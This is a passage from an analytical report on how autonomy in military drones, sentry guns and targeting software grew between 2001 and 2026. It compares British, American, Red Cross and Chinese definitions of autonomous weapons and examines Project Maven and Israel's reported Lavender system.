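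Approval also depends on a radio link, and transmissions can reveal a stealth aircraft. BAE's display at the 2016 Farnborough air show showed a drone going silent, finding missile sites, and then renewing contact to get permission to attack. An enemy could have stopped the attack by jamming that link. A commander who badly needed the sites destroyed would therefore have a practical reason to grant permission before take-off.

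Officials were vague about whether they wanted that option. In April 2014 the MP Tom Watson asked whether anyone had tested Taranis's ability to identify or strike targets autonomously. The minister, Philip Dunne, withheld the test locations and did not say what had been tested, but replied that the ministry had "no plans to create weapons that operate without human control", according to UKPOL's *Tom Watson* (2014). Two years later BAE's programme manager, Clive Marrison, told the Daily Express that people would very probably go on making targeting decisions, but that "the Rules of Engagement could change". Burt reads this as a sign that the engineers were preparing for autonomous attack. Marrison may only have been reluctant to speak for future governments, though BAE would have had little need to say so if the design ruled the option out.

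Taranis finished a third set of flights in August 2015. Britain and France had meanwhile paid for a joint study of a combat drone, and in March 2016 they promised money for demonstrators by 2025. The demonstrators never appeared. According to a French Senate report, both governments, and Britain's in particular, thought the manufacturers' proposals too expensive for a drone alone. France then agreed in July 2017 to develop a combat aircraft with Germany, and a year later Britain, which was leaving the European Union, announced its own, the Tempest. Dassault's chief executive confirmed in February 2019 that the joint work had ended (Osborne, 2019, *Dassault Confirms Franco-British UCAV Efforts Over*), and nobody mentioned objections to autonomy as a reason.

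### nEUROn and the X-47B

France's Dassault led six European countries in building nEUROn, a stealthy demonstrator much like Taranis. Defense Industry Daily's *nEUROn & Taranis* puts the committed funding at €535 million. The aircraft first flew in December 2012 and had made 50 flights by July 2014. In 2015 it released a real bomb over a test range in northern Sweden, which Taranis had not done. It never entered service either, but in 2024 the French government launched a programme to develop a combat drone to accompany the Rafale fighter and said it would draw on nEUROn.

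Northrop Grumman built two X-47B jets for the US Navy to test whether a drone could operate from an aircraft carrier, where landing is among the hardest things a pilot does. The ship and the aircraft exchanged precise satellite positions, and the aircraft's computers calculated how to land on a deck that was moving forward and rolling. On 10 July 2013 an X-47B made two arrested landings on the USS George H. W. Bush. On a further approach that day it detected a fault in one of its navigation computers, abandoned the landing and flew to an airfield in Virginia. In April 2015 an X-47B steered its fuel probe into the basket trailed by a tanker and refuelled in flight.

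Nobody steered the X-47B during these manoeuvres, even by remote control. It was more autonomous, in the ordinary sense of the word, than any armed drone in service, but it carried no weapons. The Navy had planned to follow it with a drone for surveillance and strike. In 2016 it changed the requirement to a tanker instead, the MQ-25, largely because its fighters were spending so many flights refuelling one another.

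### A sentry gun in Korea

All these aircraft were designed so that a person approves each attack. It is disputed whether the same is true of South Korea's SGR-A1, a machine gun on a fixed mount that Samsung Techwin unveiled in 2006 for the border with North Korea. Its cameras detect movement, its software is meant to distinguish people from animals, and it can challenge an intruder through a loudspeaker and listen for a password.

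Accounts differ about whether the SGR-A1 can fire without a human decision. In 2007 the magazine IEEE Spectrum quoted a Samsung engineer who thought that a human should make the final decision to shoot, but it also reported that the gun had an automatic mode in which it could fire without one. In 2010, when the South Korean army was testing the guns on the border, a company spokesman said that they could keep watch automatically but not fire automatically. These accounts may both be true if the army's version lacked the prototype's automatic mode, or if the spokesman was describing how the army had set the guns up rather than what they were capable of. There is no public record of an SGR-A1 shooting anyone.

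A rival South Korean company, DoDAAM, gave the BBC a clearer account in 2015. It said the first version of its Super aEgis II gun turret could fire by itself, but every customer asked for safeguards because they feared a mistake. The company then required an operator to enter a password before the gun will shoot. This counts against autonomy creep, since buyers turned down automatic fire they could have had, although the account comes from the manufacturer.

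### The halfway house

Burt's 2018 report, *Off the Leash*, describes remote control as "a kind of 'halfway house'" on the way to autonomous weapons. A drone consists of an airframe, sensors, weapons, computers and a communications link, and engineers improve each of these separately. They do so for ordinary reasons: to pay fewer pilots, send less video by satellite and reduce the danger from jamming. No single upgrade produces an autonomous weapon, but once software can fly the aircraft, search an area and recognise objects, an armed force needs only to connect that software to the aircraft's weapons. Burt again argues in *Lethal and autonomous* (2019) that such weapons will probably emerge from new combinations of existing technology.

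The Predator is his best example. It began as an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft, first test-fired a Hellfire missile in February 2001, and used the missile in combat only about eight months later. British research was also producing components of the kind he describes. Under a programme that the ministry's laboratory began funding in 2013, one project designed software to let a single operator run four drone missions at once, and another worked on passing a target from a high-flying drone to a small one below it. A few years earlier, British trials had put a Tornado pilot in charge of four drones, three simulated and one an adapted airliner. The drones organised themselves and aimed their simulated weapons, but the pilot decided whether to fire.

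Burt's argument is convincing about what engineers can build. It does less well as a forecast, at least up to 2017.

| | Reaper | Watchkeeper | Taranis | X-47B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off and landing | Pilot, by hand | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, including on a carrier |
| Navigation | Waypoints or pilot | Waypoints | Waypoints, then its own route within a box | Waypoints |
| Finding targets | Crew | Crew | Software | Not attempted |
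| Approving an attack | Crew | Unarmed | Mission commander, in simulation | Unarmed |
| Outcome | Retired 2025 | Retirement due 2027 | Not developed further | Led to a tanker |

The functions in the top two rows spread to later aircraft. Protector can land itself, which the Reaper could not, and the MQ-25 is designed to operate from a carrier, as the X-47B was. Target-finding software reached trials in Taranis but went no further in that aircraft. The programme ended because of cost and diplomacy, so its end is not evidence of restraint. It does show that a working component needs new funding to enter service, which gives a government another chance to reject it. Britain and the United States are both planning combat drones again, so the pause may be short.

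Burt overstates how automated the armed drones of his time were. He lists take-off and landing among their already automated functions, which was true of some types but not of the RAF's Reapers. Elsewhere in the report, he says that current drones have "relatively few automated features". He also expects drones to be the first truly autonomous weapons, yet he cites an Arizona State University survey of 273 weapons with some autonomous functions, in which missiles were the most common type and only 19 were uncrewed aircraft. Anyone worried about machines selecting targets in 2017 therefore had more reason to examine the missiles that aircraft carried than how the aircraft were flown.

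### The military reply

Edwards, writing in a personal capacity a month after Taranis first flew, thought the word "autonomous" was the main problem. He preferred "highly automated", and argued that commanders would not want weapons they could not control. A machine might find a target but still need a human to authorise the shot. On this view, a drone's ability to land itself, which airliners also have, does not bring it closer to killing by itself.

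The British fleet supports his view. Watchkeeper flew and landed itself but never carried a weapon. Britain made its drone attacks with the Reaper, which pilots landed by hand. If automated flight led naturally to automated attack, one would expect the aircraft that landed itself to be the armed one.

His reply is weaker for aircraft like Taranis, because he counts it as an advantage that they would need little or no communication with their operators. He cites the American RQ-170 drone that Iran reportedly hijacked in 2011 as a warning against relying on communication links. An aircraft that must contact its operators for approval before every attack loses much of that advantage. Edwards already doubted that people could approve each shot where decisions must be very fast, and he admitted that there is no easily definable point at which a collection of automated parts becomes something more.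 Automated flight does not entail automated attack, but it removes the practical obstacles to it, so preventing it depends on policy.

Between 2001 and 2017, machines took over more of the flying and, in trials, the search for targets. Crews continued to approve every attack by the armed drones in service. Drones could stay over an area for many hours and attack vehicles, buildings and people, but humans chose the targets. The SGR-A1 is the one disputed case of a machine built to shoot at people without a human command. Engineers still wrote the criteria for selecting targets, including those that Taranis used.

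## Where governments drew the line, 2011 to 2024

In 2014, Philip Dunne told Parliament that Britain had no plans for weapons that operate without human control. The value of that assurance depended on how his ministry defined control and where it drew the line between automated and autonomous weapons. The ministry had set out its definitions in 2011, in a document that expressed doubt that policy would keep up with technology.

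### "Only a small technical step"

The Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), also known as Joint Doctrine Note 2/11, was a discussion document intended to "energise debate", and it stated that it did not represent a consensus. It defined an automated system as one "programmed to logically follow a pre-defined set of rules", so that anyone who knows the rules can predict what the system will do. An autonomous system had to be "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction" and able to choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. The note added that such a system would in effect be "self-aware" and would need to understand a situation as well as a person does. No unmanned aircraft in service or in development met that standard.

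*The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note, predicted that manufacturers would describe increasingly complex machines as autonomous. It told readers to consider a system only automated if it followed rules and lacked human-level understanding. A weapon could therefore search a wider area, attack more kinds of target and need less supervision without coming any closer to being classed as autonomous.

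The paper used these terms inconsistently. It described C-RAM, the land-based version of Phalanx that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, as "fully automated" in one paragraph and as an autonomous weapon system 16 paragraphs later.

They were much franker about how a drone might come to attack by itself. They imagined an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for one type of target and reports its findings to a supervisor, who authorises an attack. They wrote that "it would be only a small technical step" from there to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors. They thought this would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system properly applied the laws of war and the rules of engagement. But they thought it would be very hard in practice, because distinguishing civilians from combatants and weighing the harm to civilians both take judgement, and testing software for such tasks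 would be slow and expensive. For easily distinguished targets in uncluttered surroundings, they thought some autonomous operation was "probably achievable now", and pointed to data from Brimstone and ALARM.

In 2011, the Ministry of Defence paper "The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems" said that Britain did not intend to develop systems that operate "without human intervention in the weapon command and control chain", though it did want more automation. The paper evidently reflected worry that this policy would not hold. It described a human in the loop as a legal requirement "which we now see being eroded", and urged the country to settle quickly what machine behaviour it would accept. That passage ends with the question about an "incremental and involuntary journey" that Bode and Huelss later quoted. Staff officers asked the question to provoke a debate, so it is weak evidence that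 drift was happening, but it does show that people inside the ministry had identified the danger and asked for a decision.

### Higher-level intent

The Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017) replaced the note and kept both definitions almost word for word. It was formal doctrine, and it explained that the definitions were tied to British policy and the British interpretation of international law. Critics usually quote the "higher-level intent" test from this version.

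The 2017 text reuses the example of the aircraft that searches an area and reports to a supervisor, again in nearly the same words, but stops at the attack that a human authorises. It omits the sentence about the small technical step and the question about the involuntary journey. It explains that the older note's conceptual material was removed, that some of it would go into another publication, and that many of the issues the older note raised "have been resolved". The omissions may have been ordinary editing, since doctrine is supposed to guide staff, not speculate. But an officer who read only the 2017 text would not have learned that the ministry once considered the technical step small.

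The 2017 paper also offered reassurance that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and might never do so. It suggested that commanders and politicians would not want them anyway, because such weapons could limit their own decision-making. It promised that British weapons would "always be under human control as an absolute guarantee of human oversight". Phalanx can fire without an order, but the paper reconciled it with that promise on the grounds that "there is always a person involved in setting appropriate parameters".

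If setting parameters is enough for human control, the promise excludes hardly any weapon that an army would want to buy. A person sets parameters for every weapon that searches for its own targets, including a Harpy, whose crew decide where it flies and which radar signals it looks for.

A footnote narrowed another of the ministry's assurances, that it had no "armed autonomous aircraft systems". British doctrine does not count a weapon as an unmanned aircraft if it is designed mainly to deliver a warhead and not to be recovered, so the assurance did not cover missiles or loitering munitions, whatever their capabilities. Watts asked the ministry to clarify the same assurance in its air power doctrine of November 2022, since Britain had by then ordered Switchblade loitering munitions.

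The definitions also left a gap. A system was automated if people could predict its output from its rules, and autonomous if it understood intent. A classifier trained on examples fits neither definition, since it has no readable rules and doesn't understand a commander's intent. Under the 2011 guidance, it would have counted as automated by default, even though automated systems were considered less worrying because they were predictable.

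### The Lords object

In April 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence called the British definition "clearly out of step" with those of other governments and asked for a change within eight months, according to *Lords AI committee* by the British campaign group Article 36. Army Technology reported that the committee wanted a definition "the same, or similar" to the one used elsewhere, and warned that without agreement the country could end up "stumbling through a semantic haze into dangerous territory".

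The ministry refused within weeks. In an answer on 1 May, it wrote that it had no plans to change the definition and noted that the UN talks were still looking at the issue, according to *Autonomous Weapons* (2018) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. A later answer on the site gives the same reason, that the talks had not reached consensus on a definition. In a debate that November, Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, called this position "beyond disappointment", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018). He thought the UN group had had ample time.

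The ministry's reason was poor. The lack of an international definition is a reason not to expect agreement, but the United States still adopted its own definition in 2012. If every government waited for consensus before changing its position, no consensus would ever form.

Officials were more thoughtful than ministers. *Human-machine teaming*, a Ministry of Defence concept note published in the same month as the refusal in 2018, acknowledges in an annex that there is "no clear, definable and universally agreed boundary" between automation and autonomy. It explains that engineers call a machine autonomous if it can do its task without continuous human control, so even a landmine can qualify. In law and ethics, the word implies agency, which no existing machine has. The note suggests that it is usually more helpful to ask how much a machine can do by itself in a particular task, and how much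 direct control people want to keep. Its glossary still used the old official definition. The annex is a fair defence of that definition as philosophy, but it does not explain why a definition meant for debates about moral agency should decide which weapons a defence ministry may buy.

Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) makes the main criticism of that wording, which is that a definition set so far in the future allowed ministers to promise that Britain had no plans for autonomous weapons "without actually applying any constraint" on the development of weapons with more and more autonomy. There is no known example of a weapon that Britain gave up, or would have had to give up, because of the definition. The ministry could answer that its restraint came from other rules, especially the legal review of each new weapon and the promise of human control. Legal reviews are a real constraint,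 but they consider one weapon at a time, and creep is supposed to happen one weapon at a time. Setting parameters could satisfy the promise of human control.

However, Article 36 thought the ministry would do better to specify what control people must keep when they identify targets and decide to use force against them, at particular places and times, than to rush into a new definition.

### The American directive

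The United States drew its line much closer to weapons that already existed. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), known as Directive 3000.09, aimed to reduce the chance of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The department revised the directive in January 2023 but changed the central definition very little. An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous one is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An annotated copy in CNAS (2023) shows that the 2023 text covers "guided munitions that are capable of automated target selection", so missiles are not automatically exempt.

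The directive requires that all these weapons allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that Watts calls ambiguous and possibly elastic. It is often described as a ban or as a requirement for a human in the loop, but it is neither. An autonomous weapon outside the exempt categories also needs approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before it enters service. Under the 2023 text, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals, joined by the official in charge of research for the first and the official in charge of acquisition for the second.

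These officials must check, among other things, that developers have tested the weapon in realistic conditions, that operators can understand it, and that lawyers have reviewed it. The weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. This requirement is valuable because it directly addresses the difference between a Harpy and a HARM. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, though not the legal one, in cases of urgent military need.

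The exemptions from senior review are broad:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which include most homing missiles
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle
- autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-physical means, such as jamming, against equipment.

Mines, unguided bombs and laser-guided munitions that an operator steers are outside the directive altogether.

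The defensive exemption describes Phalanx and Patriot almost exactly. Exempting weapons the armed forces already had and requiring justification for new ones was sensible administration, but it meant that nobody had to reconsider the older weapons. The 2012 exemption did not cover selecting people as targets, and the 2023 version allows only equipment as targets. In 2023 the Pentagon also added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The original argument for automatic defence was that a crew would die if firing was delayed. That argument does not apply to an uncrewed vessel, so the exemption now also protects property.

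This small extension of an accepted practice is what the theory of creep predicts, but the Pentagon made it openly and in writing. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, comments in the CNAS copy that one addition "puts the bureaucratic machinery in place to support the review process". The revision set up a working group to help officials carry out reviews. The directive comes closer than any other official text from these years to a decision on the overall direction, because it specifies who may approve an autonomous weapon and on what grounds, but it does not limit how many they may approve.

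### The Red Cross and China

Enemark points out in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems* that the International Committee of the Red Cross adopted a similar definition. Its 2021 position defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". A person activates the weapon, which then strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general target profile, so the user does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where.

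The Red Cross definition is broader than the American one because it has no separate category for a missile aimed at a "specific target group", and because it includes mines as a rudimentary type of autonomous weapon. The organisation could use a broad definition because it did not want to ban every weapon it covered. It recommended prohibiting weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and weapons that target people, and restricting the rest by type of target, place, duration and supervision.

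China took the opposite approach in a paper for the UN talks in April 2018. It listed five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon:

1. It carries enough of a charge, or has other means, to kill.
2. No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
3. Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
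5. It learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expect.

The third and fourth items on China's list would make a weapon almost useless to an army, since it would be as likely to attack its own side as the enemy, and the law of war already prohibits indiscriminate weapons. China said at the same meetings that it would support a ban on using such weapons, but a ban defined this way would restrict China very little. Article 36's objection to the British definition applies even more strongly here, although China described the list as a minimum that others might add to.

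### Five weapons, three definitions

The table applies the American, British and Chinese definitions to weapons whose workings are already familiar. The British entry for Phalanx is the ministry's own classification, and the other entries come from applying the published wording.

| Weapon | United States, 2012 and 2023 | Britain, 2017 | China, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review | Automated | Not autonomous |
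| Radar-guided Brimstone | Semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on what its crew knows | Automated | Not autonomous |
| Harpy | Autonomous, would need senior review | Automated | Not autonomous |
| Harop with an operator | Semi-autonomous | Automated | Not autonomous |
| Reaper | Not autonomous | Remotely piloted | Not autonomous |

Phalanx counts as autonomous under the American definition, which requires only that a weapon select and engage targets by itself once activated. It is exempt from senior review because it defends a crewed ship under human supervision. It does not meet the British definition because it follows fixed rules and does not understand intent. It does not meet the Chinese definition either, because its crew can switch it off, it fires only at certain objects, and it does not learn.

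The radar-guided Brimstone missile is the hardest to classify. It is semi-autonomous if the crew fires it at a column of tanks they have already found, because the column counts as a specific target group, but autonomous if they fire it into an area where there might be tanks. Because the classification depends on how the missile is used, an inspector could not determine it by examining the hardware. The British and Chinese definitions avoid this problem by setting a threshold for autonomy that the missile cannot reach however it is used.

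The Harpy is autonomous under the American definition because its crew can launch it without any particular radar in mind. Because it does not defend a ship or a base, the senior officials would have to approve it if an American force wanted one today. It comes closer than the others to meeting the Chinese list. It is lethal and can complete its mission without a person, and Enemark doubts that its operators can always deactivate it remotely if people come near the radar. It falls short because it attacks only radars and does not learn.

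The Harop is semi-autonomous because an operator picks the target on a screen. Some accounts say that it can also home on radar signals by itself, and in that mode it would belong with the Harpy. A Reaper crew finds and selects everything the aircraft attacks, and the laser-guided missiles they fire are outside the American directive. All three governments would therefore agree on the Reaper, which people protested about most, but they disagree about Phalanx, the Harpy and some uses of Brimstone, which attracted much less attention.

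### How many autonomous weapons exist?

Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen of SIPRI published the best-known survey in 2017. It covered 381 military systems, in service or in development, that had some autonomous function. That function could be moving, targeting, gathering intelligence, working with other machines or monitoring the system's own condition, so an unarmed robot that could only drive itself qualified. It is therefore wrong to quote 381 as a count of autonomous weapons, as some people do.

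At least 49 deployed systems could detect and attack targets without human intervention. Most were defences against missiles, rockets and aircraft, and at least 89 states had automatic air defences of some kind. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that loitering munitions were the only offensive weapons known to be able to find and attack targets by themselves. Four models in service could do this, all Israeli, including the Harpy and the Harop.

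That finding is hard to reconcile with ALARM's corridor missions or Brimstone's indirect mode. SIPRI apparently regarded guided missiles as weapons whose targets people assign in advance, which is true of most missiles but not of ALARM or Brimstone in every mode. SIPRI also counted what weapons could do, whereas the Harop's category in the table above depends on what its operator does.

In 2017 the world had no autonomous weapons by the British or Chinese definitions, but about 50 types by a test close to the American one. The Red Cross definition would have added mines and probably some missiles. A rising count is therefore good evidence of creep only if the definition has stayed the same.

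### Context-appropriate human involvement

The ministry later withdrew the 2017 doctrine and replaced it with its general air power doctrine, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)* page. It did not replace the definition. In June 2022 it published *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, its policy on artificial intelligence in defence, which based the test on human involvement instead of the machine itself. Britain would oppose systems that operate "without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle", in the words Watts quotes. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, this involvement could be real-time supervision or control through parameters people set beforehand.

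The ministry had followed half of Article 36's 2018 suggestion. It had stopped arguing about what a machine understands and started discussing human control, but it did not specify what control people must keep. Under one of its ethical principles, which Enemark quotes, the level of control "will vary according to the context and capabilities of each AI-enabled system".

That flexibility makes sense because a gun that shoots at missiles over the open sea needs different procedures from a drone over a town. Enemark accepts that different weapons can meet a standard of meaningful control in different ways. But the policy sets no minimum level of human involvement. A Reaper crew that watches a house for six hours satisfies it, and so, on a permissive reading, does a planner who enters a search area and a target type and then has no further role. The word "lifecycle" loosens the policy further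 because it includes design and testing, which may take place years before an attack.

The wording of British policy changed as the weapons changed. In 2011 the ministry ruled out weapons without human intervention in the command chain. In 2017 it promised human control and counted setting parameters as control. By 2022 it required human involvement appropriate to the context. Each version is a little easier to satisfy than the one before. Bode and Huelss would expect standards to follow practice in this way, but silently, whereas the ministry published every step. The 2022 policy was not simply a retreat, because it also covers ethics, testing and responsibility more fully than its predecessors.

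### Proceed with caution

A second Lords committee, on AI in weapon systems, considered the question in 2023 under Lord Lisvane. Enemark and Watts both advised it that Britain should align its definition more closely with the American one. Its report, *Proceed with Caution*, came out on 1 December 2023 and proposed definitions for two levels of autonomy, according to Airforce Technology. "Fully" autonomous systems can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force by themselves after someone has switched them on. "Partially" autonomous systems have some autonomy over decisions in these critical functions.

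The upper level is close to the American definition, so it would have included Phalanx and the Harpy. The lower level would have covered a large share of modern guided weapons. The committee also wanted the government to seek "democratic endorsement" for autonomous weapons and to give Parliament a larger role in decisions about them, according to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*. It was asking for an overall decision about autonomy, which autonomy creep is supposed to lack.

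In February 2024, in the *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, UK ministers welcomed the committee's report but declined to adopt any definition of autonomous weapons. The Ministry of Defence had told the inquiry that the term had acquired meanings beyond its literal one, and that a narrow definition would soon be out of date and could hinder international talks. Ministers also argued that existing law prohibited the conduct that worried the committee.

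Their most candid reason, quoted in Drone Wars' *Proceed in Harmony* (2024), was that outlawing autonomous weapons by treaty "represents a threat to UK Defence interests", and that the debate had come "at the worst possible time", given Russia's actions in Ukraine. Drone Wars ridiculed the idea that a definition could make Britain more vulnerable to Russia. That is a little unfair, since the government seems to have feared that a definition would be the first step towards a ban, which Britain would obey and Russia might not.

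A government can define a weapon and still oppose a treaty against it, as the United States did for more than a decade. The American definition also weakens the argument that definitions go out of date, because it remained almost unchanged from 2012 to 2023 while image recognition improved greatly. It lasted because it describes what the weapon does without an operator and does not mention the technology inside. To deal with unforeseen developments, Lisvane suggested agreeing in advance on how to amend the definition.

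In the debate of April 2024, some peers wanted far more caution while others wanted fewer restraints so that Britain could get ahead of its adversaries, according to Computer Weekly's *Lords split over UK government approach to autonomous weapons*. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024) records that Lord Clement-Jones asked ministers what was preventing them from adopting a definition and how new international law would threaten British defence.

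A better argument against relying on a definition than the government's is that any fixed line gives designers a reason to stop just short of it, perhaps by adding an approval button that nobody has time to use properly. Enemark observes that officials sometimes justify a weapon by saying it is not "fully autonomous", although a machine that performs most of the functions may already leave people with too little control. Adopting the American definition would still have helped Britain, because Parliament could then have asked which British weapons met it and who had approved them. Without a definition, ministers could keep answering that Britain had no such weapons, and nobody could check whether that was true.

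A simple account of drift does not easily explain the ministers' refusal. Staff officers asked for a clear policy in 2011, and parliamentary committees asked for a usable definition in 2018 and 2023. Ministers considered these requests and rejected them, giving reasons. They chose to keep deciding weapon by weapon and deliberately left open how much autonomy to accept overall.

Between 2011 and 2024, these texts added no functions to any weapon and did not change how anyone wrote target criteria. Britain's requirement for human involvement became easier to meet, and setting parameters before an attack could be enough. The United States added limits on area and time to its review. It kept its defensive exemption limited to equipment targets but extended it to the protection of uncrewed vessels.

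## Machine learning in target selection, 2017 to 2026

The official definitions of 2011 to 2024 all apply to weapons. Software that draws up a list of targets does not fire weapons, so the American directive, as published, does not require senior officials to review it. In 2017 the Pentagon began building such software based on machine learning. In 2026 American forces used it to help attack more than 1,000 targets in Iran within a day, including a primary school.

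### What a trained classifier does with an image

When a system matches stored signatures, engineers can predict many of its mistakes by checking which other objects produce a similar pattern. A trained image classifier uses adjustable weights instead of a stored picture of a tank. It multiplies the numbers that make up an image by these weights, adds the results and repeats this through many layers to produce a score for each category. Training adjusts the weights to fit the labels, so the classifier can use any feature that separates the labelled pictures, including features the developers never intended it to use. If most of the tanks in the training images stood on sand, sand may raise the score for "tank".

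Developers then test the classifier on labelled images that they kept out of training. If those images came from the same drones, places and seasons as the training images, a good result applies only to similar conditions. Snow, a new camera angle or a different kind of roof may have no effect on accuracy or may ruin it, and developers usually have to test each change to find out.

A classifier's confidence is a poor guide to whether an object belongs to any of the categories it was trained on. Software commonly turns scores into percentages with a formula that makes them add up to 100. For two categories with scores *a* and *b*, the first gets e^a / (e^a + e^b). If a classifier trained only on tanks and lorries scores a combine harvester 4 for tank and 1 for lorry, the formula gives a 95 per cent probability of a tank. That figure depends only on the difference between the two scores, so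 it can be high even when neither label fits. Developers can add a category for "neither", but the classifier has to learn that from examples too.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study of how the US Army developed its targeting software, reports that American soldiers in exercises noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. According to figures Bloomberg published the same year, the software correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the army's own analysts. The training images were mostly of deserts, and the software did worse elsewhere.

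### From drone video to target lists

The Pentagon started Project Maven because it had far more video than its staff could watch. Bob Work, the deputy secretary of defense, signed the founding memo in 2017 and put a Marine intelligence officer, Colonel Drew Cukor, in charge. The first task was to train software to label objects in drone footage from the Middle East.

Google was an early contractor on the project. In the spring of 2018, more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw and to promise never to build technology for war. Google replied that its software only flagged images for human review and was for "non-offensive" uses, but that June it told staff it would not renew the contract. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, became the main industry partner, and the protest had no visible effect on the project's direction.

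The US Army then worked to connect the labels to weapons. From 2020 its 18th Airborne Corps developed what became the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which developers revised the software every 90 days. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the result as a single map that drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command in 2024. Large language models, which answer questions in ordinary prose, came next. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's model, Claude, to classified networks. NATO bought a version of Maven for its military headquarters in March 2025, after a procurement of about six months. Britain is planning its own Digital Targeting Web. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, by then the deputy secretary, ordered that Maven become a permanent programme with its own budget line.

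Google described its software as non-offensive in 2018, but the project it belonged to later helped to direct strikes. Employees who had objected to the labelling because of where it might lead were right to be concerned. This history looks like creep from Google's side, but more deliberate from inside the Pentagon, where the expansion had named sponsors and dated memos. Probasco finds that Cukor had wanted from the start to use AI to connect intelligence with operations, and had written about the idea before Maven existed. Work's memo referred to integrating AI "across operations", which was broad enough to cover nearly everything that followed.

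### What Maven proposes and what a person approves

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the system at a Palantir conference in March 2026. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), he said commanders could identify a target and choose how to strike it by clicking on a screen, a process that had once required eight or nine separate systems. The table combines descriptions by Klare, CSIS and Probasco.

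| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Puts a yellow box around possible targets in video and satellite images | Checks the label |
| Choosing | Lists targets by type and ranks them by importance | Selects or dismisses them |
| Matching | Ranks available aircraft and launchers by time, distance and fuel | Picks one |
| Approving | Passes the request up the chain of command | Authorises and orders the strike |
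| Assessing | Collects damage reports and can produce a new list | Judges the result |

Maven does not fire on its own, and it does much that has little to do with selecting targets, such as showing where friendly forces are. But an operator who sees only the boxed objects and the top of a ranked list can reject a wrongly labelled lorry, yet cannot catch the error when the software overlooks a launcher or fails to retrieve evidence.

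General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps and later Central Command, judged the developers by how efficient targeting became. In the exercises, about 20 people matched the output of a targeting cell that had employed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Army leaders set a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, counting targets both chosen and dismissed. At that rate, a team of 20 would have an average of 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision, or less per person if two people had to agree.

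Cutting the staff by a factor of 100 need not cut the analysis by as much. Cukor has said that before Maven, analysts spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If that was true of the 2003 cell, its 2,000 people spent as much time on analysis as 60 people doing nothing else. With software doing all the gathering, 20 people could spend a third as much time on analysis. This is a very rough estimate, since Cukor gave the percentages in a remark in an interview, but it suggests that Maven removed a lot of clerical work and some judgement as well.

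CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Nearly all its evidence is about speed, and part of its description comes from Palantir's unpublished documents. Supporting the claim about quality would require a count of wrong targets before and after Maven was introduced, which neither CSIS nor Probasco provides.

### Gospel and Lavender

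Israel's systems raise a harder problem because one of them, Lavender, reportedly selected people, rating individuals in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Another system, Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and the Israeli army has acknowledged using it to produce targets quickly.

Nearly everything public about Lavender comes from one investigation, which the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. He interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with these systems. The Guardian's report the same day used the same interviews, so it is not separate confirmation. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by an American air force officer, states as fact that Israel has used both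 systems for years to generate recommendations, but cites another website.

According to the officers, engineers trained Lavender on data about known militants, and it then searched for similar patterns among Gaza's other residents. A person's score could rise if they belonged to a messaging group with a known militant or changed phones often. At its peak the system listed as many as 37,000 people. Staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent of them correct. After that check, about two weeks into the war, the army reportedly allowed officers to treat the list almost as an order. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

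Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or a little over ten hours if twenty reviewers shared the work. At a 10 per cent error rate, 3,700 people would be on the list wrongly. If the staff estimated that rate from a sample of 400 names, the true rate could plausibly lie between 7 and 13 per cent, or roughly 2,600 to 4,800 people. None of these figures is a count of people killed, since the army did not attack everyone on the list.

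The error rate would also depend on the army's cutoff score, which the officers said changed. Lowering the cutoff adds people whom the system rates as less likely to be militants, so the share of mistakes should rise as the list grows. Checking a person's sex would catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man who had been given a militant's old phone.

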